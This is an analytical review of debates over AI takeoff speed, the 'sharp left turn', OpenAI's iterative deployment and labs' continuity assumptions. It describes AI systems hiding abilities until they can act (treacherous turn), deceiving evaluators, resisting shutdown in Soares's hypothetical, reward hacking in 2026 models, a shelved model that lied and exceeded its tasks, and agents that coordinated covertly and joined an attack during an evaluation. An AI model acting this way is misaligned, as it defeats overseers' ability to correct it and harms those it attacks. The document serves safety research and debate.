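MIRI published the 2021 online conversations. In *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"*, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's 2018 essay passage by passage at the request of the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Christiano expected weaker AI to transform the economy before the most powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought regulation and slow adoption would keep AI's economic effects small, and that AGI would first appear as a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale.

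Yudkowsky granted that a slightly worse system would come first, but he denied that its effects would be only slightly smaller. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but far less than 10% of the human impact on the environment.

In another of his examples, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators does nothing wrong because it expects to get caught, while an AI that can hide everything misbehaves. The operators see the weaker system avoiding whatever they disapprove of and conclude that it is well behaved. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn again, with a very small difference in ability between the safe system and the dangerous one.

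Christiano later replied that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, so training would weed out any system that held back. This is a good answer to the worry about hidden abilities but a weaker one to the worry about hidden aims, since a system could do excellent work for years while waiting for an opportunity to act on its aims.

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for predictions to bet on and found very few. Yudkowsky suggested events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as average programmers earning $10 million a year or a developer spending $10 trillion on training one model. Christiano didn't expect many such salaries, and he expected the $10 trillion model only after people had faced the risk from misaligned AI. They did disagree about whether the world economy would double within a four-year period before the world ended, but if Yudkowsky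 was right, he could hardly collect until just before everyone died. Christiano proposed paying out early if, for example, output grew by 50% in a year after growing by less than 10% the year before.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what had already happened. In a discussion with Ajeya Cotra, Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had been. In another conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames, would falsify Christiano's view of modern AI if the report was true. Two weeks earlier, he had called a different result "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. As with the steamship Great Eastern, whether a result counted as a jump depended on which trend it was compared with, and they had not agreed on one beforehand.

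### The mathematics olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one short-term disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance that an AI would win gold in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. Christiano gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem. He thought gold was more likely because solving four problems is sometimes enough, and an AI might get lucky with an easy set.

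In July 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its Gemini Deep Think model had solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad. The contest's coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. OpenAI also reported a gold-level result. Its researcher Alexander Wei, whom Willison quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said the model had worked under the students' time limits, without tools or internet access. In a clarification on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, Christiano addressed some confusion about whether the deadline was the contest itself or the end of the year. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

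So Yudkowsky won, and Christiano had worked out in advance how much that should count. One way to score two forecasters is to compare the probabilities they gave to what happened:

log₂(16% / 8%) = 1 bit

Without a gold medal, Christiano would have gained log₂(92% / 84%), or about an eighth of a bit. If this were the only evidence and both forecasts reflected the men's deeper views, a reader who had trusted them equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano doubted that the forecasts reflected those views. He moved his remark about doubling Yudkowsky's weight to a footnote and explained that neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

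Christiano said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. But he thought it would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extend. A gold medal also provides no direct evidence about the transfer claim, since neither man had made a forecast about a safety method.

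A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* thought Christiano's overall record was slightly better than Yudkowsky's. The commenter also reported that Christiano had recently put the chance of a slow takeoff, by his own definition, at only 40%. The figure is second-hand, but if accurate it would be a substantial change for Christiano, who made the best-known case for slow takeoff.

### The argument that methods will fail together

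In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a list of 43 points about why he expected AGI to kill everyone. MIRI later put out a revised edition. The same month, Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, concentrated on the difficulty he considered most central and called it the "sharp left turn". Their argument about safety methods has roughly these premises:

1. At some point developers will run a system that could kill everyone if it is misaligned. They have to get this "first critical try" right, because they can't learn from failing it.
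2. They therefore have to develop their safety methods on weaker systems and rely on them in a stronger one, which has different options and may think in different ways.
3. Some problems will not appear in the weaker systems. For example, a system can't be tempted by a real chance to overpower its developers until it has one.
4. Ability will probably rise quickly, so many of the assumptions behind the safety methods will break at about the same time.
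5. Abilities generalise further than alignment. A system that learns to reason well can use that skill in unfamiliar situations, but the training that made it behave well does not reach as far.

If all five are true, methods that looked reliable on weak systems are likely to fail together on a strong one.

Soares explained the last premise by arguing that good reasoning has a simple underlying structure, so that many kinds of training push a system towards it, but that nothing comparable pushes the system towards the goals its developers want. He compared this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but humans evolved hunger and sexual desire rather than a wish for descendants. Once they were clever enough to understand the difference, they invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

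Soares also imagined a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in video games. The AI learns to follow goals stated in English, to let certain characters remove it from the game, and to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft. It also answers moral questions correctly, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes able to reason well far outside its training. The methods that corrected its factual errors still work, but it begins to resist being shut down, because a system that has been shut down can't achieve its goals. Soares did not think such a jump in capability required the AI to redesign itself, since humans are far more capable than chimpanzees without being able to rewrite their own brains.

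The fourth premise matters because backup safeguards help much less when they share a weakness. Suppose a laboratory has three safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous actions, independently of one another. Only one dangerous action in 1,000 would get past all three. If there is also a 5% chance that a jump in ability has disabled all of them, the expected rate rises to about 51 in 1,000, but tests on the previous model would still show one in 1,000. If ability rose slowly instead, one safeguard might fail while the other two still worked, which would give the laboratory a warning.

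### The replies

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* answered Yudkowsky's list on 19 June 2022. On 12 August, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, which collects ratings and comments from eight members of the team. They gave their own views, not the company's. They often agreed with a point as Yudkowsky had stated it but disagreed about how much danger followed from it.

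| Point in Yudkowsky's list | Response of the eight |
|---|---|
| An unaligned superintelligence could easily take over | Among the most agreed |
| Some problems appear only in dangerous situations | Among the most agreed |
| Training on an exact goal doesn't make a system pursue that goal | Among the most agreed |
| Many problems will not appear at safe levels of ability | Among the most divided |
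| Fast gains may break many safety assumptions at once | Among the most divided |
| Abilities generalise further than alignment | Among the most divided |
| Safety requires a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops others from building dangerous AI | Among the most rejected |

The team therefore largely accepted that failure would be catastrophic and split over the premises that connect present safety methods to failure.

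Christiano agreed that developers have to get the first critical try right, but he objected to inferring that they can't learn anything about alignment beforehand. They can build small models of alignment failures, work on theory, and set standards for understanding a network's internal workings. Two of the DeepMind researchers mostly agreed with the first-try claim but called it misleading, citing Christiano's objection. Yudkowsky grants in his list that developers can gather a lot of information from weaker systems, so the disagreement is about how much of it will still apply to more capable ones.

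Christiano said that no foreseeable way of building AI requires one big transfer from weak to strong systems, and that developers would keep training the system as it gradually became more intelligent. One DeepMind researcher similarly asked why anyone would rely on generalisation instead of training the system to behave well in the dangerous conditions themselves.

Yudkowsky argues in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" that developers can't let a system try to kill them, mark the attempt as wrong and train on the result. Continuous training can shrink the gap between the last safe test and the first dangerous use, but it can't include failures nobody would survive. It also requires intermediate systems and time to retrain them, so it supports the claim that safety methods will transfer to more capable systems only if progress is gradual.

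Both replies to the worry about late-appearing problems rely on producing the problems early. Christiano thought researchers could study deceptive behaviour in advance. He argued that if they fail to solve deception, the problems it hides make no difference, because everyone dies anyway, and if they solve it, they can see and study those other problems. DeepMind's researchers suggested producing examples of problems such as an AI tampering with its own reward. Yudkowsky had already considered this approach. He wrote that researchers would have to foresee the right problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that carry over to the real ones, which he thought sounded "possibly kinda hard".

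Christiano called Yudkowsky's expectation of sharp gains "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". The DeepMind team listed whether capabilities will increase smoothly among the questions underlying its members' disagreements, and one member pointed out that fast gains need not be discontinuous. Christiano still expected AI to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable in years rather than decades, with "a real chance that it's months". He also thought an AI takeover could well look like an abrupt coup. A laboratory that needs two years to adapt its safeguards would be too slow on either Christiano's or Yudkowsky's view.

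Christiano partly accepted the claim that abilities generalise further than alignment. He thought an AI's tendency to model the world accurately would be more robust than a learned habit of being nice. However, he considered evolution a weak analogy because developers can shape training deliberately, and he preferred to compare training to animal breeding. If people were bred for friendliness, he thought they would quite likely stay friendly across the present range of human ability. If the smartest friendly people ran the breeding programme carefully, he thought the friendliness might break down only far beyond that range. His view is more hopeful than Soares's, but it still has the method failing at some point.

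Some of the DeepMind researchers doubted the asymmetry. One accepted it as the default but noted that people generalise their own values to new situations, so AGI might too. Another thought "help this agent" could be a fairly simple core for alignment, though Soares had said no such core existed.

A reader of Soares's post raised a different difficulty, about timing. Matter and energy are the same thing, but people have harnessed enormous amounts of energy without being able to create large piles of matter, because even a little matter takes so much energy to make. Similarly, accurate reasoning and the ruthless pursuit of goals might share a structure but emerge at very different times. AI could then become very useful for alignment research before it became dangerous. Krakovna wrote in a later note that deception did seem to be lagging a bit behind usefulness so far.

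*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite argument, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It attributes the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how closely people would supervise the AI. Its author ended up mostly pessimistic.

### Failure without a new kind of AI

*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) restates older arguments about misalignment for machine-learning researchers by walking through an illustrative training process for an AGI. Like work on prosaic alignment, it assumes that AGI will resemble familiar systems, but it still argues that realistic training could plausibly produce systems with goals that people would find very undesirable. It adds that such systems will probably pursue those goals unless people take substantial action.

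Ngo described three ways in which reinforcement learning could produce a misaligned network: it could learn to plan towards a range of goals, get more reward by deceiving the people who judge it, and generalise in ways that undermine its obedience. None of this requires a new theory of intelligence or a machine that rewrites itself.

Deception is the simplest case. Suppose a person rewards reports that seem accurate and catches 90% of false ones. A network that writes false reports only when the person will miss them will earn as much reward as an honest one, and more if the false reports are more pleasing. More training of the same kind won't correct this, and may make the network better at recognising when the person will miss a false report.

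The resemblance claim could therefore be true even if the transfer claim is false. Christiano started with familiar methods because they give researchers something to experiment on. But Ngo's argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability. A system could learn to exploit its judges a little more with each round of training, as in the earlier example of tired engineers approving longer and longer programs.

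### Which recent observations count

To test the transfer claim, researchers need to apply a safety method to a weaker system and then, without adapting it, to a stronger one. Most of the striking results of 2025 and 2026 did not come from such tests. The olympiad medals showed ability. The faster progress that METR measured at Anthropic bears on how gradual AI development is and how much time safety teams will have, but it doesn't show whether any particular safeguard still works.

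Good behaviour from current models is also weak evidence. Soares predicted that systems would get better at various alignment tests before the sharp left turn, and that this would create a false sense of security. Christiano's view also implies that they would improve, so the improvement favours neither view. Soares admitted that sceptics of his view were likely to remain sceptical until it was too late, and called this inconvenient. He said that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a left turn might too. He could not specify the thresholds but hoped he would recognise them.

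Some of the reward hacking results in 2026 models are more informative. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when its prompt identified the test as a benchmark, unlike Fable 5.1. If that small experiment is right, a test that gave a fair picture of Fable 5.1 did not transfer to its closely related successor and gave misleading results. This was a failure of measurement, though, and an outsider found it quickly with no harm done. Yudkowsky's side can cite it as a new problem that came with greater ability, while Christiano's side can cite how easily someone caught it.

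During training, OpenAI's o3 relied increasingly on what its grader would supposedly reward, which fits Ngo's account of how training with familiar methods can go wrong. But that training run included no safety training, so it can't show a safety method failing. If OpenAI achieved GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate of reward hacking by finding failures and retraining, that supports Christiano's picture of continuous correction, but it is weak evidence about methods that have to work the first time.

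A more decisive experiment would test one unchanged safeguard on each new model for several years. If Christiano is right, the safeguard should usually get worse gradually, leaving time to replace it. If Soares is right, it could keep working well until a system became general enough to be dangerous, and then fail along with other safeguards. Researchers could safely observe every stage except the last, where the two views differ most.

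## Deployment as a way of learning, from the GPT-3 API to ChatGPT

Christiano thought developers could keep correcting AI systems as the systems gradually became more capable. By 2022 OpenAI was already doing something similar by releasing a model, watching how customers used it, and applying what it learned to the next one. The company had delayed GPT-2's release to reduce the danger, but after GPT-3 it increasingly argued that releasing models was how it learned to make them safer.

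### Access that OpenAI could withdraw

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and receive text back. Customers never got a copy of the model, so OpenAI could cut off anyone who used it for harassment or spam by closing their account, whereas it had no way to cut off someone who had downloaded GPT-2.

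OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. The income would help pay for research, and few other organisations could afford to run such large models. OpenAI also couldn't predict how people would use them, so "it feels inherently safer to release them via an API". In the same announcement, the company said that working with customers would help it understand how deploying future systems would go.

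At first OpenAI admitted only selected customers and reviewed each application before it went live. Reviewers asked who would use the application and how open-ended it was, since a program that wrote unlimited text on any subject was easier to misuse than one whose output a person checked. This caution also limited what OpenAI could learn, because its early customers were an unusual group. The waiting list had started with OpenAI's employees, so it favoured people they knew.

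OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, when tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3, according to ITPro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available*.

### InstructGPT

GPT-3 had learned to continue a text, which is different from doing what a customer asks. When OpenAI's researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which wrote the story. They adapted the 2017 method of learning from human preferences:

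1. About 40 contractors, called labelers, wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 requests.
2. For about 33,000 requests, labelers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A reward model learned to predict which answers they preferred.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the first model to write answers that the reward model scored highly, using about 31,000 requests.

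Many of the requests came from customers who were trying an earlier version, so the product was already supplying training material for its successor.

In the third step, training tries to increase

*r* − β log(*p*_new / *p*_old)

Here *r* is the reward model's score for an answer, *p*_new is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and *p*_old is that probability after the first step. If the model becomes ten times as likely to give an answer and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 points. The penalty keeps the model from drifting toward strange answers that the reward model scores highly but no labeler would like. To preserve GPT-3's other abilities, the researchers also mixed some of its original training text into the training.

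The labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, they preferred its answers 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers on tasks such as summarising a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The reinforcement learning for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power of GPT-3's original training.

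These are good results for an inexpensive method, but they mostly measure what labelers liked. The labelers hadn't written the customers' requests, so they had to guess what the customers wanted. Two labelers agreed about 73% of the time. On TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, the small model that beat GPT-3 on preference was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of its own size, although the larger InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3.

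Training a model to follow instructions also made it better at following harmful ones. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but much more when the prompt asked for toxicity. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike acknowledged in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that this could make misuse easier. OpenAI still made InstructGPT the default on its API in January 2022, after more than a year of trials with customers. This was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product.

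Ouyang and colleagues justified working on current models by citing the "clear empirical feedback loop of what works and what does not". They conceded that they were not directly facing problems that arise only with superhuman systems. InstructGPT followed some instructions in French and answered some questions about code, although both were rare in its training. This is evidence that the training carries over to new tasks, but it is weak evidence about models whose work people can't judge, because people could still judge these answers.

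### What customers taught OpenAI

In March 2022 OpenAI reviewed its experience with the API and described "insights we couldn't have gained without the experience of real-world deployment". It had prepared mainly for misleading political content and malware. It then stopped hundreds of people or groups who were trying to misuse GPT-3, often for other purposes, such as acting out racist fantasies or advertising dubious medical products. The medical spam is a fair example of a harm that OpenAI discovered through use, though it was not entirely unexpected. The company had forbidden spam in 2020, but this kind had not featured prominently in its risk assessment.

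OpenAI also found, in a trial with a few customers, that limiting the length of GPT-3's output hardly affected how often people broke the rules. It had set the limit as a safeguard because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading material might be more dangerous. The GPT-2 reader surveys could not have revealed this, since they tested whole news stories.

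Five months later, in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu called the API "a rich feedback loop about how well our alignment techniques actually work". Some customers found InstructGPT much less creative than the original GPT-3, which OpenAI had not noticed in its own tests. The three researchers also said that success with customers might not last, because most requests to the API were easy for people to check, and on harder ones a model might learn to tell its evaluators what they wanted to hear.

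In "Our approach to alignment research", published in August 2022, OpenAI said it expected the transition to AGI to be "somewhat continuous". If there were major jumps or a change of method, most lessons from aligning models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful. OpenAI hoped that AI would eventually do most alignment research, but warned that even the weakest model able to help might be too dangerous to use without better alignment.

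ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) called it the "latest step" in its iterative deployment and hoped for "valuable user feedback on issues that we are not already aware of". It offered prizes of up to $500 in API credits for feedback, and planned to apply what it learned to more capable systems.

In March, OpenAI had recommended starting with a small number of users, and most of its staff seem to have expected a small launch. According to a press report quoted by Willison (2023), the highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. A million people tried ChatGPT within five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't know it had launched. OpenAI got far more feedback than it expected, but it also exposed far more people to faults it had not yet found.

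### The loop and what it needs

In iterative deployment, a company releases a system, watches for misuse and errors, and corrects what it can in the next release. For example, InstructGPT tended to accept false premises. When someone asked it about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015, it replied that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506. OpenAI chose this example for its announcement, so it doesn't show how often the correction worked. Researchers had also noticed the fault by using InstructGPT themselves, so finding it didn't require a public release.

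Release is more useful for finding rare problems. Suppose a model fails badly once in a million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of including a failure. If a million people each have ten conversations, there will be about ten failures. But the company also has to hear about them. If each affected user has a 1% chance of reporting the failure, there is only about a 10% chance that anyone will.

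The loop makes later systems safer only under certain conditions:

| What the loop needs | Example where this holds | Example where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the harm | Spam for dubious medical products | A false answer that the reader believes |
| People can recover from it | OpenAI closes a spammer's account | A model helps someone start an epidemic |
| The next system has similar faults | InstructGPT and ChatGPT, trained in nearly the same way | A new model has learned to hide its actions |
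| There is enough time between systems | InstructGPT's year of trials | A new model comes out every month, but a correction takes six |

Ordinary use would not reveal false answers that readers believe. If ChatGPT gives a tenant a convincing but wrong explanation of a lease, the tenant may thank it and rate the answer highly. Training on such ratings would make the next model better at sounding convincing. OpenAI had already seen a milder version of this in ChatGPT, which was too wordy partly because its trainers preferred long answers that looked thorough. Wordiness is easier to notice than an error in the lease explanation, which the tenant might need a lawyer to find.

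The deployment loop depends on successive systems having similar faults, so it too assumes that lessons transfer, but only from one system to the next. If each step is small, that assumption is easier to satisfy than the claim that lessons from GPT-3 will hold for a superintelligence. OpenAI later called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. But the loop can't help with Yudkowsky's first critical try, because a failure there would allow no recovery.

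The time between systems depends partly on when companies choose to release them. If a correction takes six months and a company releases one model a year, the next model can include it. If the company releases a model every month, five more will come out before the correction is ready. Gradual progress helps because each of those models is probably similar to the last, but the company is no longer using what it learns from one release to correct the next.

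### "Planning for AGI and beyond"

OpenAI made its first full public argument for this approach in February 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It argued that releasing weaker systems would leave fewer situations in which people had only one chance to get something right. This would also give the public and governments time to understand AI, adapt the economy and introduce regulation "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI thought expert predictions about AI had mostly been wrong, so it preferred "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" to planning everything in advance.

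The company also said it would significantly change its plans if releases began to do more harm than good, for instance by helping malicious people or accelerating an unsafe race, but it didn't say how it would measure this. It thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, but expected the final stages to be fast even if the transition began slowly. On that forecast, the company would have the least time to learn from its releases when mistakes would do the most harm.

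Scott Alexander replied in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that this was a case for going much more slowly. He argued that a company that really wanted gradual change would release one system, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and was expected to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander thought nobody could believe that society had adapted even to ChatGPT.

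He then speculated about why a careful company might hurry anyway, though he had not asked OpenAI. It might want to build a lead now so that it could slow down later, when extra time for safety research would be more useful. It might want to use up the easy improvements in algorithms now, so that later progress would depend on computer hardware, which grows slowly and is hard to hide. Or it might hope that an early accident would frighten people into acting while there was still time.

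Alexander doubted that these plans would work. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's, so OpenAI was not building much of a lead. Alignment researchers told him they already had plenty to study in existing models. The plans also required companies that were hurrying to show restraint later, when they would have more to lose by it.

The argument about algorithms is the most interesting of the three because it offers a way to make progress more gradual by speeding it up. This works only if the easy improvements run out. In their experiments, Patel and Han found large gains from better data and model designs between 2019 and 2025, which suggests that the easy improvements did not run out soon after Alexander wrote.

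Altman had shared a draft with Nate Soares of MIRI, who objected to the central claim. Soares expected some sharp changes that releasing weak systems would not smooth out. He also pointed out that researchers can learn about a model by studying its internal workings, and he thought existing models offered years of such work. Before publication, Altman changed the stated aim of gradual release from *avoiding* situations with only one chance to get AGI right to *minimizing* them. This was a real concession, but Soares thought Altman had mostly changed the wording to allow for other views without engaging with the arguments behind them.

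### Who learns, who adapts and who speeds up

Alexander and OpenAI were arguing about several effects of release at once. OpenAI learns by watching how people use its models. It can do much of this with a limited group, as it did with the early API customers, and wait as long as it likes before admitting more people. It can also share the results. OpenAI and other developers jointly recommended that companies publish what they learned about misuse, which would let a laboratory learn from a rival's release without releasing a model itself.

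Society needs wider access to a model in order to adapt to it. A private trial isn't enough for a teacher to plan for AI-written essays, and a legislator may not take the subject seriously until constituents start using AI. ChatGPT probably did more to help society adapt than two years of the API. But adaptation also takes time. If a school spends a year writing rules for one model, its students may be using a very different one by the time the rules take effect.

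Competitors also learn from a release what is possible and what customers want. Alexander noted that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031. He thought they had probably overreacted, but if they were right, alignment researchers had eight years left instead of twenty and would have to work 2.5 times as fast to achieve as much. Experience with released models would have to speed up their work that much just to make up for the lost time. Not all of the lost time would be OpenAI's fault, since other laboratories might have made the same advances a little later.

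A company may learn a great deal from a release and still leave the world less prepared, if the release gives everyone else less time to prepare. OpenAI acknowledged the danger of a race when it qualified its position in 2023, but a company can't learn from customer feedback how much it has accelerated its rivals.

### Learning before release, 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI was releasing models much faster than the loop of deploying and learning could comfortably handle. It launched GPT-6 Astra early in the month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna a couple of weeks later, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, researchers had found that the model ignored instructions,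 tried to deceive them and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

This counts in OpenAI's favour because it gave up a launch it had expected within weeks. But it found these faults without releasing the model, which weakens the claim that a company needs public use to learn about them. Customers are still likely to find misuse that nobody inside the company thought of. Researchers can test for deception without customers, by setting up situations that tempt a model to deceive them and checking what it does. These tests may still miss a model that recognises the situation and behaves well.

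The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is harder to reconcile with the 2020 idea of safety through controlled access. METR (2026) found that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and taken part in the attack during an evaluation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model was involved. The harm came from one of the tests meant to make release safer, so OpenAI had no customer to ban or launch to cancel.

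OpenAI learned from the incident. It tightened its controls on network access and permissions and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. METR wanted such learning to become routine. According to The Decoder, it asked AI companies to log these incidents and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. This would be a loop of testing, observation and correction inside the laboratory, with the same weaknesses as the public loop and fewer outsiders able to notice a problem.

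Labs now routinely have stronger models than the ones they sell. That gives them time to find faults before customers do, but the public adapts to systems the labs have already surpassed.

OpenAI's 2023 promise to change course applied to its deployment plans. It has since called for global standards on "when and how development should slow or stop" (OpenAI). The difference matters because a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

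## Did the labs argue for continuity or adopt it?

A company can learn from one release how to make the next one safe only if the two systems are fairly similar, and OpenAI rarely explained why it expected them to be. Researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic often left the same gap. The main documents of 2016 to 2022 show how large it was. Each can receive one of four grades for each claim in the continuity premise:

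- Argued: the authors give reasons for the claim.
- Asserted: they state it without reasons.
- Required: their method or plan needs the claim, but they don't say so.
- Avoided: they word the text so that it holds whether the claim is true or false.

Silence counts as "required" if something in the document depends on the claim, and as "avoided" if nothing does.

### Twelve documents

| Document | Resemblance | Gradualness | Transfer |
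|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues on concrete problems, 2016 | Avoided: learning systems "not the only possible paradigms" | Avoided: no forecast of pace | Asserted: research "robustly useful" |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Avoided: defines AGI by what it can do | Asserted: "broad societal impact before AGI" | Avoided: names no research method |
| Christiano and colleagues on amplification, 2018 | Required: future AI must learn by training | Required: ability must grow gradually in training | Argued: each model helps to supervise the next |
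| Leike and colleagues on reward modeling, 2018 | Avoided: methods other than deep networks would do | Required: each agent must be able to help judge the next | Argued: holds step by step if errors stay bounded |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, 2019 | Avoided: concerns one text generator | Avoided: fears misuse, not a jump | Asserted: practice for later decisions |
| Kaplan and colleagues on scaling laws, 2020 | Argued: larger transformers keep improving | Argued: for pretraining loss only | Avoided: no safety method |
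| OpenAI's GPT-3 API announcement, 2020 | Required: later systems must be like GPT-3 | Required: lessons must reach the next system | Asserted: customers will teach it about future releases |
| Askell and colleagues on a language assistant, 2021 | Argued: general-purpose systems already exist | Required: failures must show in time | Avoided: failed methods would also be informative |
| Ganguli and colleagues on surprise, 2022 | Argued: predictable loss attracts investment | Argued: smooth loss, but sudden abilities | Avoided: asks for tests of each model |
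| Ouyang and colleagues on InstructGPT, 2022 | Required: later models must learn from feedback | Required: lessons must reach the next model | Argued: training carried over to French and code |
| OpenAI on its alignment research, 2022 | Asserted: no change of method expected | Asserted: "somewhat continuous" | Argued: feedback is a building block for later methods |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT announcement, 2022 | Required: the successor must have similar faults | Required: lessons must reach the next system | Asserted: lessons will help with stronger systems |

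The labs mostly adopted the premise of gradual progress without arguing for it. Six of the twelve documents depend on this premise without stating it, and two more state it without giving a reason. Only two research papers offer evidence for it, and that evidence covers only pretraining loss. None of the twelve contains an argument that AI's general abilities will rise without large jumps.

The labs did more to support the transfer claim. Leike and colleagues, for example, suggested that a more capable agent might be easier to align because it may already have learned concepts people want to teach it, such as fairness and cooperation. But they also said that a higher-performing agent is more likely to do something its designers didn't foresee, which could make it harder to align.

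Some of the grades are open to dispute. The Charter's grade for gradualness could just as well be "required", because its two-year trigger works only if people can see AGI coming. The amplification paper's "required" for resemblance is a little unfair, since any paper about training has to assume systems that learn.

### Whether OpenAI cited its own staff

OpenAI's Charter does not cite Christiano's 2018 essay on gradual progress or any other source. This is a small fault, since few organisations would fill a one-page statement of principles with references.

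The lack of an argument is harder to excuse in August 2022, when OpenAI published a much longer account of its alignment research. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu named Christiano's iterated amplification among the techniques the company wanted to use. But they gave no reason or reference for expecting a "somewhat continuous" transition to AGI. By then they could have pointed to Christiano's essay, AI Impacts' history of technological jumps and OpenAI's own scaling laws. OpenAI again gave no reasons in 2025, when it announced that it had changed its mind and now saw progress as continuous.

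*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out before either of Christiano's essays. Leike and colleagues at DeepMind cited his technical work in 2018 but made no claim about the pace of progress that would have needed support. Google DeepMind was the first lab to use his argument in a safety plan, and it did not do so until April 2025.

### DeepMind names the assumption

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) listed five assumptions behind Google DeepMind's plan and gave evidence for each. One, "approximate continuity", is that general AI capabilities "will scale fairly smoothly and predictably" with computing power, research effort and data. They did not assume that progress would be smooth or predictable over time. If AI took over AI research, research effort could multiply within months and capabilities could shoot up with it, but progress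 would still be continuous in their sense.

Shah and colleagues gave four reasons for expecting gradual progress. The most general is that progress in a crowded field comes from many separate lines of work. If their contributions add up, a breakthrough in one changes the total little. With a hundred equal lines, doubling the output of one raises the total by 1%. If the lines depend on each other, the slowest one holds the rest back. A project with five equally long stages gets only 20% shorter when AI makes one of them instantaneous. They compared this reasoning with AI Impacts' case studies, which also suggest that large jumps are rare.

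Another reason is that average scores over many tests have been fairly predictable, though the evidence is uneven. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power the model needed. Owen's predictions, for models with ten times the computing power of those in the data, were off by as much as 20 points. With an error that large, a lab could expect its next model to score 60% and get one that scores 80%, which its safeguards might not be ready for.

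On single tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to scoring over 90% in one step. GPT-3 did this on a set of maths word problems and GPT-4 on a test called Hindsight Neglect, each with at least roughly ten times the computing power of the previous model. A more forgiving scoring rule can often make such jumps disappear, but Shah and colleagues were wary of this argument. Researchers may find the rule that makes progress look smooth only after the jump has happened, and users usually care whether the model completes the task.

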